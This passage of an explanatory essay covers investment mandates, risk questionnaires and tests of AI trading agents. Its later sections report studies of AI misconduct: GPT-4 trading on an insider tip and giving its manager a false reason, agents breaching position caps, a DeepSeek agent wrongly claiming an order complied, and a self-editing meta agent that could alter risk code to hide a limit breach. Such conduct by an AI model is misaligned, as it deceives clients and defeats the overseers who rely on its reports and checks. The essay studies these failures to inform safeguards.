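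The reports failed because the portfolio managers could change the risk figures before clients saw them. No limit on risk could have helped clients who checked it against false figures. The altered figures matched the originals to 13 decimal places apart from the changed digits, so a simple automatic comparison would have found the changes. Clients could ask whoever calculates the risk figures to send them directly, or have an independent firm calculate them from the custodian's list of positions.

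Allianz Global Investors pleaded guilty to criminal charges and admitted failing to implement key risk controls. It and its parent agreed to pay over $5 billion in restitution, and the firm also owed the SEC a $675 million penalty. Together, these sums were many times the fees the firm had earned. The plea also automatically disqualified it from advising American investment funds for ten years.

The incentives for individual managers look weaker. According to the SEC's *Gregoire P. Tournant; Trevor L. Taylor; Stephen G. Bond-Nelson* (2025), the lead manager, Tournant, forfeited $17.6 million and paid a fine of $250,000, about 1.4% of the forfeiture. He also received 18 months of home incarceration and a permanent ban from the industry. Those are serious punishments, but the fine alone would hardly deter someone who saw even a modest chance of never being caught. A client can do little about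 the criminal penalties, but can make discovery more likely by getting the numbers from someone other than the manager.

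## Does the mandate record what the client wants?

A manager who obeys every limit and reports honestly will still serve a client badly if the mandate misstates what the client wants. Unilever's trustees and Mercury had professional advisers, yet they ended up in court over the meaning of one sentence about risk. A private client usually has less help, and signs a mandate based on a form and perhaps an hour's conversation with an adviser.

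### From answers to a portfolio

Suppose the retired client with $500,000 is new to the firm and has not yet chosen a mix of shares and bonds. The firm must by law learn enough to judge what suits them, so it sends a questionnaire about income, spending, investment experience, plans for the money and likely reactions to a large loss. In an interview, an adviser can follow up on answers that seem odd or contradictory. The firm then turns the answers into a risk profile, often a single number, and matches it to a model portfolio, a standard mix that it runs for everyone with a similar profile. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) notes that the American automated adviser Wealthfront scored its clients from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5, which allowed only 20 different scores.

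Clients can easily misread such forms. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) warn firms against technical language, layouts that steer people towards an answer, and questions that cover several matters. They also tell firms not to make the client confirm that an investment is suitable, because judging suitability is the firm's job.

Like an IPS, the profile has to reflect both willingness to take risk and capacity to bear a loss, and for this client the two conflict. The client stayed calm through the 2008 crash and says a 30% fall wouldn't worry them, so the firm picks a model portfolio with 80% in shares. But in two years the client must pay $200,000 for a place in a retirement community, and after that they will need $20,000 a year from the portfolio. If shares fall 40% just before the payment is due and bonds hold their value, the portfolio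 drops from $500,000 to $340,000. After paying, the client has $140,000 left, which is seven years of spending instead of 15, ignoring growth and inflation.

Averaging a client's scores for willingness and capacity would hide the problem. A client with 9 out of 10 for willingness and 3 for capacity would get a 6, which describes neither. A better plan would keep the $200,000 in cash and short-term bonds and put 80% of the remaining $300,000 into shares, which would then make up 48% of the total. The same crash would cost $96,000 and leave $204,000 after the payment, or about ten years of spending. The adviser can only suggest this if they know about the payment. ESMA's examples of information a firm may need include future commitments such as a property purchase.

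### How much of the client reaches the portfolio?

Two findings give good reason to doubt that a questionnaire accurately measures a client's willingness to take risk. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2003 experiment in which Yook and Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found low correlations between the results. It also cites evidence that people accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

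Low correlations between questionnaires limit how useful any one score can be. If each questionnaire measures true risk tolerance plus its own random error, and two equally accurate ones have a correlation of 0.5, then half the variation in each score is error. A firm that matched portfolios perfectly to those scores would be matching them partly to error.

Researchers have also tested whether the scores predict what people do. *Predicting Financial Risk Tolerance and Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2024) compared several questionnaires and tests, and found that the tests based on economic theory had similar predictive power. This is some evidence that those tests measure the same thing, though they could do so and still predict poorly. Larry Swedroe, who writes about investment research, summarizes a Canadian study of 192 investors and 155 advisers, along with the earlier work it reviewed. He reports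 that many questionnaires failed to measure risk tolerance accurately, and that investors often acted against their answers. Acting against an answer doesn't always mean the answer was wrong, because a client who promised to hold their investments through a crash may have sold after losing their job, not because they misjudged their tolerance for risk.

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) examined the portfolios themselves, using records from four Canadian financial institutions on more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. Clients' risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation, financial knowledge and other characteristics together explained 12% of the variation in their allocations to shares. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and combining it with the client's characteristics explained 30%.

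Advisers did pay some attention to the forms. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% in shares and the most risk-tolerant about 80%. But moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share allocation by 20 percentage points, or $100,000 of our client's money. In a 2014 working paper based mainly on three of the firms, Foerster and colleagues found that this was about as large as the difference between clients with "low to moderate" risk tolerance and those with "high" tolerance.

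To test whether cautious clients were choosing cautious advisers, the researchers followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from the mix typical of the old adviser's clients and towards the mix typical of the new one's. In the working paper, the researchers also found that the adviser's identity mattered about as much for advisers with varied clients as for advisers whose clients were alike, which is hard to explain by clients choosing like-minded advisers.

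Another objection is that the forms may be too inaccurate to explain much, even if advisers tailor portfolios carefully to what they learn in conversation. In response, the working paper cites a Swedish study that explained only 11.5% of the variation using administrative records. This response is incomplete, because such records don't show how somebody feels about losses. Among clients who switched advisers, stable differences between individuals explained 30% of the variation, and adding the adviser raised this to 45%. So clients probably influence their portfolios in ways the form doesn't capture, but the adviser still has a large separate effect.

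These advisers could not trade without their clients' agreement, so the clients had at least accepted the portfolios. Clients would have had fewer chances to object with a discretionary manager.

In the working paper, the strongest predictor of a client's share allocation was the adviser's own. The advisers may still have been acting loyally. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to, including in expensive, actively managed funds. A duty of loyalty does little about an adviser who sincerely assumes that the client wants what the adviser wants. The clients were also paying for tailoring they mostly didn't get. Their portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than funds that adjust the mix by age alone, a difference of $7,500 a year on $500,000.

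Software that treated every form the same way would remove the differences between advisers, but it would apply its designers' assumptions to every client.

### Learning from the client's choices

An automated adviser could also watch what the client chooses. Alsabah and colleagues designed an algorithm that does this. Each month it either picks a portfolio itself or asks the client to pick one. In the version they simulate, the client is choosing what proportion of the money, w, to put in shares, and wants to maximize:

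expected return − θ × variance

Here θ is the client's risk aversion. If shares have an expected return of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and a safe asset earns r, the best choice of w satisfies:

θ = (μ − r) / (2wσ²)

The algorithm can therefore calculate θ from the client's choice. In average market conditions, the simulation uses monthly values of 0.875% for μ, 0.2% for r and 4% for σ. A client who picks 60% in shares has a θ of about 3.5. If the same client picks 50%, 60% and 70% on three occasions, the three θ values average 3.58, which corresponds to 59% in shares.

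Asking takes up the client's time. Alsabah and colleagues assume it takes an hour a month, worth $29.51, or 0.08% of a typical $37,500 account. In their simulation, the algorithm asks the client five times in each of three market conditions and then decides alone. Within two years, it does almost as well as an adviser who knew the client's preferences from the start. It also beats a client who chooses alone, even when the client's time costs nothing, because averaging several choices cancels out some of the mistakes in each.

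Averaging only works if the client is right on average, and the model assumes they are. If a client always takes too much risk, the algorithm will learn to do the same. CFA Institute's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* lists using a client's actual behavior to set the risk tolerance for a long-term portfolio among its "ill-advised approaches". Choices also reveal a client's willingness to take risk much better than their capacity to take it. If the retired client picks 80% in shares five times, the algorithm will learn that they like 80%, but it won't learn about the $200,000 payment.

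### How often should the adviser ask?

A client's circumstances and attitudes change, so old answers become unreliable, but recent market returns can distort new ones. Capponi and colleagues model this trade-off. In their model, clients overstate their risk aversion after poor returns and understate it after good ones. The error depends on the average return since the last consultation. That average fluctuates less over longer periods, so the error tends to be smaller when consultations are further apart.

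They measure the average relative gap between the risk tolerance the adviser acts on and the client's true tolerance. In simpler notation, their approximate formula is:

gap ≈ 0.8 × [(1 − s) × m + s × √(m² + c²)]

The typical distortion from the client's mood, m, is the client's sensitivity to market returns times the market's monthly volatility, divided by the square root of the number of months between consultations. The average chance that the client's situation has changed since the last consultation is s, and the typical size of such a change is c.

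The paper's illustrations use a 5% chance of a change each month, a c of 0.64, yearly market volatility of 20% and, in one case, a sensitivity of 4. With these values the formula gives:

| Months between consultations | Distortion from mood (m) | Chance that the answers are out of date (s) | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2.5% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 7.5% | 12% |
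| 6 | 0.09 | 12.5% | 13% |
| 12 | 0.07 | 27.5% | 18% |

Consulting this client every four months is best, and consulting them every month is about as bad as consulting them once a year. If the client is half as sensitive to the market, the best interval falls to between two and three months. It gets longer when markets are more volatile and shorter when the client's life is less settled. Wealthfront similarly let clients change their risk score at most once a month, and encouraged anyone who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another manager.

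This result assumes that a client's mood reflects the average return since the last meeting. If it reflects last week's headlines instead, waiting longer won't make the client's answers more reliable. The trade-off also applies much more to feelings about risk than to facts. A crash doesn't change the size of the retired client's $200,000 payment, so the firm should want to hear about the payment immediately. An adviser could therefore ask clients to report new commitments at any time, but discuss their attitude to risk on a fixed schedule.

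Capponi and colleagues also ask whether the adviser should sometimes go against the client's wishes. Clients tend to want fewer shares in a recession, when the expected reward for taking risk is usually higher. In their model, keeping a fixed mix throughout is a reasonable compromise. But they assume that caution after a market fall is a bias, and a client who has just been through their first crash may have learned something true about themselves. The client and manager could settle this beforehand, for instance by agreeing that a request to sell most of the shares takes effect only after 30 days.

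### Disclosure, translation and execution

When an AI system makes the decision, there is an extra step between the client's wishes and the investment. The client tells the manager some of what matters, the manager turns this into instructions, and the system acts on them. Kurz and colleagues divide any departure from the client's intention into three parts, one for each step. If the client never mentions the retirement community, that is a disclosure error. If the client mentions it but the manager enters "no major payments planned", that is a translation error. If the system has the right instructions and still puts the $200,000 into shares, that is an execution error.

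They measure each part by comparing four decisions. Let a₀ be the decision that the agreed mandate would produce with complete information, a_D the decision based on what the client disclosed, a_T the decision based on what the manager passed on, and a_X the decision the system actually issued. F scores each one under the agreed mandate and the true facts. The total loss is then:

F(a₀) − F(a_X) = [F(a₀) − F(a_D)] + [F(a_D) − F(a_T)] + [F(a_T) − F(a_X)]

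In one of their small examples, the mandate gives the client's interests a weight of 3/4 and the manager's a weight of 1/4, and the best service scores 7/8. The manager mistakenly gives the system a client weight of 1/2. The system follows this instruction and picks a service that scores 13/16 under the real mandate. Translation causes a loss of 1/16, while disclosure and execution cause none. A manager who tested only whether the system followed its instructions would find no fault. Errors at different steps can also cancel out, so a good final decision doesn't prove that every step went well.

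Kurz and colleagues also prove that no system working from an incomplete record can guarantee every client the best portfolio. If two clients have identical records but different best portfolios, a system that follows a fixed rule must give both the same portfolio, so it fails at least one of them. A system that chooses at random can't guarantee success either, because any portfolio it might give one client it might also give the other, and no portfolio is best for both.

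Their example is an entrepreneur with €4 million from selling a business, who may have a debt to pay within a year. Portfolio B keeps €1.2 million in assets the client can sell quickly and scores 36 on a measure that combines return and liquidity. Portfolio C keeps €2 million in such assets and scores 27. If the debt is €0.2 million, B is best. If it is €1.8 million, B leaves the client €0.6 million short, and only C covers the debt.

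If the system doesn't know how large the debt is, it can choose C for safety, but a client with the small debt then gets a worse portfolio than they could have had. It could also guess from what it knows about similar people. If one in ten entrepreneurs with this record has the large debt, choosing B is right for nine in ten and leaves the tenth €600,000 short. More computing power doesn't change this, because nothing in the two records distinguishes the clients. The system has to get more information or defer its decision.

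### What happened in the simulation

Kurz and colleagues then simulated errors in disclosure and translation. They wrote four mandates, for a client who had sold a business, a retiree drawing on savings, a client with debts in a foreign currency, and a client with too much money in a few holdings. Each mandate had an original and a corrected version of the client's liabilities, giving eight decision states. The system chose among combinations of three portfolios and three levels of service, plus a basic reference service that held cash. With complete instructions, it made the intended choice in all eight states.

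| Error introduced | Result across the eight states |
| --- | --- |
| The client's liabilities recorded as zero | Two choices broke the client's liquidity requirement |
| The manager's terms replaced by free labor and 100 available hours | Two choices needed more supervision than the manager could provide |
| The weight on the client's interests changed to 0.35 | Four choices changed, but all stayed within the limits |

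The system followed its instructions every time. The third error is the most worrying for a client, because a compliance check that tested only for broken limits would have passed all four altered choices.

A weight can be transmitted correctly and still give a misleading impression of whose interests come first. The foreign-currency mandate gave the client's interests a weight of 0.85, but one euro for the manager counted as much as 10 × 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.76 euros, for the client. This happened because the formula measured the client's results in units of 10% of the client's wealth and the manager's in units of 1%. The system chose a more expensive service that cost the client €2,264 on the mandate's own measure and earned the manager an extra €10,381. In six of the eight states, it chose a higher level of service than was best for the client.

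Kurz and colleagues argue that managers' interests affect the service anyway, and that writing them down lets a reviewer see the trade-off. They also propose that a reviewer should not approve such a choice without evidence that the client gets some further benefit worth at least as much as what they give up. That safeguard is important because recording a conflict of interest in a formula does not make it acceptable, and few clients would notice that a weight of 0.85 could put the manager first.

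The researchers made up the mandates, preferences, fees and growth forecasts, but used real exchange rates and bond yields. They also introduced the errors deliberately. The counts therefore show how a bad record can lead to a bad decision, but don't measure how often this happens at real firms.

A correct record doesn't guarantee a good result either. When Kurz and colleagues applied the exchange rates and yields of 2022 to the chosen portfolios, clients ended up on average €77,967 worse off than with the reference service. The system pursued the right goal, but the mandates' forecasts were too narrow. The five-year yield rose by about 2.9 percentage points, while the worst case in the forecasts was a rise of 1.5.

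### What a more capable agent can repair

Execution errors look quite fixable. In another test, Kurz and colleagues gave AI systems invented client files and checked whether they made the right recommendation or correctly held back. A single AI agent got 30 of 42 cases right, a team of agents got 22, and an ordinary program with fixed rules got all 42. Most of the agents' failures happened because they included unnecessary figures in their requests to a calculator, which then rejected them. After the researchers improved the instructions and the calculator, both the single agent and the team got all 42 right. The retest used the same cases, so the changes may suit those cases unusually well.

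A capable agent could also ask better questions. One of the constructed retirees has a pension of €24,000 a year, spends €5,000 a month and must make a separate payment of €60,000. To cover three years, this client needs a reserve of:

(60,000 − 24,000) × 3 + 60,000 = €168,000

A questionnaire in the same file lists the spending as €3,000 a month, which would reduce the reserve to €96,000. An agent that notices the contradiction can ask which figure is right before it invests the other €72,000. It could also learn more from the answers a firm already has. *Reconciling Self-Assessed with Psychometric Risk Tolerance* proposes a model that uses standard bank questionnaires to estimate the score a client would get on a more careful psychological test.

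Deciding which questions are worth the client's time is harder. Kurz and colleagues propose asking an optional question only if the answer could change the choice by enough to matter. They found an example where this rule failed: the system asked about neither of two missing facts because neither alone would change the choice, although the two together would. A better agent could consider combinations of facts. It might also think of a question that nobody had put on the form, such as whether a retired client plans to move. The simulated systems didn't have to come up with new questions, because the researchers had given them a list of the facts they might need.

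No agent can use a fact that nobody has supplied and no available record reveals. With permission to read the client's bank statements, an agent might find a deposit already paid to the retirement community, but it would not find a promise to help a daughter buy a house or a decision the client hasn't made yet. In such cases it can keep a larger reserve or state its assumptions, for example that the client will need no more than $50,000 in any of the next five years. A client who reads that may remember the $200,000 payment. If they don't read it, or would rather not mention the payment, even a brilliant agent will put the money in shares.

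## What happens when AI systems manage money under a mandate?

Suppose the retired client does mention the $200,000 payment, and the firm records it correctly. Software then has to carry out the mandate, as simple programs have done for more than a decade. Newer systems built on language models make far more decisions themselves, and researchers have begun to test how well they follow their instructions.

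### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that manages portfolios by fixed rules. The client answers a questionnaire, the service picks a mix of index funds, and a program trades in the account without asking the client. If the client's plan puts 48% of the portfolio in shares and the rules allow a drift of five percentage points, the program sells shares once they pass 53%. The law usually treats this as a full discretionary mandate, although the program has almost no discretion, because anyone with the rules and the day's prices could work out what it will do next.

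*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied customers of an Indian brokerage who adopted an automated portfolio tool. The portfolios of customers who had owned only a few shares became more diversified and less volatile. Customers who were already diversified gained little. The tool proposed trades for the customer to approve, so the study tested automated advice rather than a discretionary mandate, though both involve much the same calculations.

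Software can therefore hold a mandate competently when it has few permitted actions and a clear rule for choosing among them. The people who write the rules exercise most of the judgment, so the client depends on the firm to control who can change them. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) describes a failure of this control at Two Sigma, a quantitative fund manager. The firm settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher had altered its live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. The FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading firms also found outdated policies, unclear accountability and too little testing. Although these examples come from trading firms, a robo-adviser's clients depend on the same kind of control.

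### 44 agents and one policy statement

Ang and colleagues let software decide much more. Their 44 AI agents do the analytical work of an institution's investment staff, while ordinary code does the arithmetic. One agent assesses the state of the economy. Others forecast the return and risk of each asset class, and another estimates how the classes move together. Then 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method. One searches the literature for a method the others don't use, and another tries to differ as much as possible from the rest.

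Each of the 21 reviews two rival portfolios, and all of them vote. A "chief risk officer" agent, which has no vote, measures the risk of every proposal and checks it against the IPS. Finally, a "chief investment officer" agent combines the proposals and writes a memo for the human committee.

The three layers of the investment policy statement (IPS) set the permitted investments, the objective, and how far the portfolio may depart from a benchmark of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Ang and colleagues ran the system once, in March 2026, to illustrate how it works.

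| Layer | Term | Hard or soft | Result in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted investments | 18 asset classes, held through exchange-traded funds | Hard limit | Kept |
| Objective | Return of 3–4% a year above inflation | Soft target | 6.87% expected, or about 4.5% above current inflation |
| Objective | Volatility of 8–12% a year | Soft target | 7.54% |
| Objective | Drawdown (fall from a peak) of at most 25% | Soft target | 25.6% in a simulation of 1996–2026 |
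| Active risk budget | Tracking error of at most 6% | Hard limit | 2.41% |

The agents may miss a soft target if they think this serves the policy's overall purpose, but the memo must report the miss so the committee can discuss it. In this run, the system recommended about 45% in shares, 42% in bonds, 8% in cash and 5% in gold, commodities and property funds. It missed two soft targets, and the chief investment officer agent did not add riskier assets just to get volatility back up to 8%.

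The portfolio's volatility was below the policy's target, but its simulated drawdown was slightly above the target. Scaling the same mix up to 8% volatility would increase the drawdown to about 27%, and at 12% volatility it would reach about 41%. Reducing the drawdown to 25% would require lowering volatility to about 7.4%. On this history, the recommended mix could not meet both targets at any level of risk, so the committee should probably change one of them. Unilever and Mercury had a similar mismatch in their contract and discovered it in court. Here, the soft targets let the committee see the mismatch before anyone had lost money.

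The run is a weak test of the hard limits, because the portfolio used less than half of its tracking-error allowance. The limit is also very loose. If the gap between share and bond returns has a standard deviation of 16% a year, as in the endowment example, a manager using index funds could hold anything from 22.5% to 97.5% in shares and stay within the 6% limit. Keeping risk near the level the client wants therefore depends mostly on the soft targets, which in turn depend on a committee that reads the memo.

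### How much did the agents check one another?

Ang and colleagues do not present the run as evidence of good performance. Running the system again for the same date might produce a different portfolio. No one can test it fairly on past markets either, because the language models' training data already includes what happened. The system's portfolio had a smaller simulated drawdown than the benchmark's 34.3%, mainly because it held fewer shares. The researchers, who run firms in this business, say only live results can settle whether the system beats a human team.

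The agents' vote also had limited influence on the final portfolio. They ranked the maximum diversification method first, but the chief investment officer agent gave it a weight of 3.1%, less than the 4.8% it would have received in an equal split among the 21 methods. The method they ranked 19th, which holds each asset class in proportion to its market value, got 11.1%. Ang and colleagues defend this as intentional, saying that the vote screens proposals and brings out disagreements, while the final step favored methods close to the average because return forecasts were unreliable. That is a reasonable way to build a portfolio, but a committee that hears about 42 peer reviews and a vote may think the winning proposals shaped the result much more than they did.

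Peer review is also less useful if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of error half the time. Two independent reviewers will both miss it one time in four, but two copies of one model that miss the same errors will both miss it half the time. Ang and colleagues consider shared mistakes the risk most likely to worry an institution's chief investment officer, and suggest using models from several companies. The fixed formulas behind many of the portfolios help too, since a bad judgment by a language model can't change them.

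A July 2026 critique of Ang and colleagues on CFA Institute's *Enterprising Investor* blog is more pessimistic. It cites research in which reviewing agents tended to endorse the work they were supposed to challenge, and adding reviewers sped up agreement without improving its accuracy. If one agent misreads the investment policy statement, later agents may also take the misreading as fact, so that they all share it by the time they vote.

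### Why the agents can't edit the policy

After each rebalancing, a "meta agent" compares the system's forecasts with actual returns over the past three years. It looks for systematic errors, then rewrites the other agents' instructions and code to correct them. A person must approve any change above a set threshold of importance, and the meta agent makes smaller changes alone. It can't edit the IPS or the instructions for checking compliance with it.

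The exception is important because the meta agent's job is to improve results. If the 6% limit had kept the portfolio out of the best-performing markets for three years, raising it to 8% would look like an improvement. But it would also change how much risk the client takes, which is the client's decision.

Protecting the wording of the IPS may not be enough. Western Asset's staff got past a ban by changing a security's type. Similarly, an agent that could edit the code for estimating risk could make a tracking error of 6.5% appear as 5.5%, and so appear to meet the client's 6% limit without changing it. The protected files should therefore include everything used to measure the portfolio against the policy.

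The threshold for human approval is another weak point. The *Enterprising Investor* critique notes that minor edits to an agent's instructions can cause large changes in its behavior, so an edit that looks too small to need approval may in fact need it. CFA Institute also warns of "governance drift", in which a firm widens a limit to avoid constant overrides and never tightens it again.

This leaves the committee with a lot to do, and Ang and colleagues acknowledge that it may approve the memo without thinking. People who monitor automated systems often lose track of what the system is doing. The researchers suggest requiring the committee to record its response to every missed target. In the March run, the members would have had to write down why they accepted a 25.6% drawdown, and someone might then have noticed that the two targets conflicted.

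### Profit and obedience

A manager can make money while breaking the client's limits, or stay within the limits but lie about the reason for a trade. Tests of AI agents have to measure profit, obedience and honesty separately, because a good score on one is poor evidence about the others.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two in a live contest, along with how well each agent explained its use of the rules. For 30 days from April 13, 2026, five language models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares at real prices with simulated money, making decisions every four hours. In one version, the models had to follow a ranked set of rules. System limits, such as a cap on borrowing, ranked first, followed by the client's hard limits, including a maximum of 15% in any one asset, and then soft preferences, such as keeping 5–15% in cash. The instructions called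 profit the "primary mission" and described the hard rules as boundaries that the agent could not cross.

| Model | Return over 30 days | Pass rate on hard rules | Score for explaining the rules (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.8% | 88% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 68% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.4% | 61% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 89% | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 83% | 0.78 |

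DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, but GPT-5.4 failed the hard rules more than twice as often. A client who looked only at the account balance could not have seen this difference. Thirty days of returns are also weak evidence of skill, and the models' ranking by return changed repeatedly during the month.

Most of the hard-rule failures involved the 15% cap. GPT-5.4 broke it 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. The models generally recognized the rule but got the sum wrong because they failed to combine existing holdings, planned purchases and price changes. They also tended to treat 15% as a target, so even a small price rise could put them over it.

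The soft preferences had a different problem, which was that they could be expensive to follow. The client discouraged trades smaller than 10% of the account, and also discouraged doing nothing at two decision points in a row. Unless an exception applied, an agent that followed both would trade at least 10% of the account three times a day, or 90 times in 30 days. Zhao and colleagues put the cost at about 0.15% per trade:

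90 × 10% × 0.15% = 1.35% of the account in a month

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often did not trade when the client wanted activity. This counted as a failure to follow instructions, but it may have been good judgment.

### Putting the limit outside the model

An ordinary program can do the sum that GPT-5.4 got wrong, so several designs enforce the limits outside the language model. In *MemTrial* (2026), the agent proposes a portfolio, and a separate calculation adjusts it to fit the investor's cap on risky assets and minimum for defensive ones. If the agent proposes 80% in risky assets and the cap is 60%, the calculation reduces the share to no more than 60%. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies the main engineering problem as building overrides that the agent can't bypass and that stop bad orders without delaying good ones too much.

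Someone still has to turn the client's wishes into numbers. *OpenPM* (2026) does this once, before the agent starts. "Conservative" becomes a limit of 5% in any one company and 10% in cash, while "balanced" allows up to 10% per company and "aggressive" up to 25%. A language model translates freer descriptions, such as "a cautious retiree", and attaches a confidence level. If confidence is low or the description is contradictory, the system flags the problem and uses the balanced limits. That default seems wrong for a cautious client, and asking the client would be safer, because the balanced limits allow twice as much in one company as the conservative ones.

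An outside check also needs accurate data. In another version of the *LiveMACE* contest, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a trade and then looked at its account, which still showed the old positions because of a fault in the simulator. The agent treated the order as delayed and placed it again several times. Zhao and colleagues discarded the run and fixed the fault. A check that counted recent orders as well as recorded holdings could have stopped the repeats once they reached a limit.

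### Does a cautious instruction produce better orders?

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in September 2026. Each model started with $100,000 and made 30 decisions over ten simulated days. The trading rules were loosely based on those of American, Chinese and Hong Kong markets, or came from two invented sets. Some rules banned short selling or the resale of shares bought the same day. Others blocked trades after a large price move, and the simulation included price jumps of about 15% to trigger them. A program checked every order and refused any that broke a rule, so the figures count attempted violations.

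Overall, 8.0% of the orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke a market rule, compared with 11.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable and 11.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Too few sessions with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished for a reliable average. The researchers told some traders to prioritize preserving capital and others to take calculated risks for high returns. The cautious traders had a much lower average breach rate, at least partly because they often placed no orders and the averages count a session without orders as having no breaches. Dividing each average by the share of sessions that had orders roughly corrects for this.

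| Model | Breach rate, aggressive | Breach rate, cautious | Cautious sessions with no orders | Cautious rate when the model traded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.8% | 3.2% | 85% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable | 13.7% | 9.2% | 21% | about 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.8% | 8.9% | 34% | about 14% |

The 21% figure comes from only about 11 sessions, so it doesn't show that caution made Astra worse. But for all three models, most or all of the apparent improvement came from trading less. That may suit a client who wants a quiet account, but the word "conservative" would be of little use to one who wants an active manager that also follows the rules.

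Pressure for profit had mixed effects. When the instructions made profit the only goal and told the trader to "push every boundary", the breach rate was higher than under a neutral instruction for Astra (11.7% versus 6.9%) and Claude Fable (13.6% versus 7.2%), but slightly lower for Kimi (12.3% versus 13.6%). The groups faced different simulated prices, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

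Instructions can also lose their effect over time. In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models mandates ranging from strict capital preservation to aggressive growth and ran them through simulated markets. Some agents received the mandate only at the start, while others saw it again before every decision. In a market crash, the difference in behavior between the two groups was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. Repeating irrelevant regulatory text instead had little effect, which suggests that the content of the reminder mattered.

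The researchers conclude that a mandate's influence weakens as market information accumulates. Another explanation is that small early differences in the agents' holdings grew as the simulation went on. Reminding agents of their mandates does not always help. In calm markets, reminders kept cautious agents closer to their mandates but made aggressive agents behave worse, perhaps by pushing them to trade without good reason. A check outside the model is more dependable than a reminder for limits that the client can express as a number.

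### Honest reports

A trade based on inside information can satisfy every numerical limit, such as a cap on position size, so the client has to rely on the manager's account of why it traded. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) showed that an AI system's account can be false. In the experiment, GPT-4 played an automated trader at an invented firm that was under pressure to improve its results. A colleague passed on a tip about a merger, and GPT-4 had been told that management would not approve of using such information. It often bought the shares anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

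GPT-4 is now an old model, but researchers still use the scenario and have made it more exact. *When Agents Collude* (2026), which extends it to teams of agents, counts a report as deceptive if it leaves out the inside source, even if everything else in the report is true. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) varies whether the manager already knows about the tip. An agent that hides the tip only from a manager who doesn't know about it is probably trying to mislead, while one that leaves it out in both cases may just write poor reports.

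A report can also be false without any plan to deceive. In one *ReguSim* session, the older DeepSeek V4 Pro observed that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule. An agent can also follow the rules but explain its decisions poorly. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 88% of its hard-rule checks in *LiveMACE*, but many of its compliant decisions showed little sign that it had checked the rules, and some relied on wrong figures for its own holdings. It might do much worse if its usual habits happened to break a rule.

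Using a second AI system to review the first helps only if the reviewer checks the facts for itself. Luo and colleagues gave four models 256 orders from earlier sessions, half of which the program had refused, and asked which ones to accept. Claude Fable approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19, although it was told to treat the explanation only as a claim to check. Telling it exactly which figures to check reduced the number to 2. It never rejected a good order in any of these conditions. The explanations had no clear effect on the other three models.

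In a final condition, the reviewers could see the program's decision on each order. Three of them approved almost none of the bad orders, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still approved about 14%, even though the record it was given showed that the program had refused them. A client should therefore give the program the power to block an order, and not let another model overrule it.

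## Which parts of the mandate carry over to AI agents outside finance?

A program can refuse an order that would push one share above 15% of a portfolio, because the order, the holding and the cap are all numbers. Much of the other work people give AI agents is harder to check. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), agents already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people, but nobody has a reliable way to confirm who is behind a transaction. The article is by the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that is writing standards for this.

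Suppose a small charity runs free eye clinics in rural towns on 100 days a year. It gives an AI agent $200,000 to buy supplies and book staff travel for one year. That is $2,000 per clinic day, spread over about 400 orders. The charity's director might draft this mandate:

| Part | Draft clause | What a similar clause relies on in investing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Keep every clinic supplied and staffed at low cost, without endangering patients or staff | Money as a common measure of results |
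| Permitted acts | Buy supplies, book travel for named staff, request quotes, cancel and return orders. No loans, hiring or contracts over 12 months | Software and brokers that can refuse an order |
| Caps | $200,000 for the year, $3,000 a day, $2,000 per order | One record of everything the client owns |
| Benchmark | Last year's purchases at this year's prices | Published indexes and daily prices |
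| Reports | A weekly list of orders, and immediate notice of any breach or shortage | A custodian with its own records |
| Escalation | Ask before using a new medical supplier or spending over $500 on anything non-refundable | Few urgent questions, and investments the client can usually sell |
| Expiry and withdrawal | Ends on December 31, or whenever the director withdraws it | A custodian that can stop taking the manager's orders |

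The charity can copy the wording of an investment mandate fairly easily, but it has to find substitutes for most of the third column.

### What a signed mandate can check

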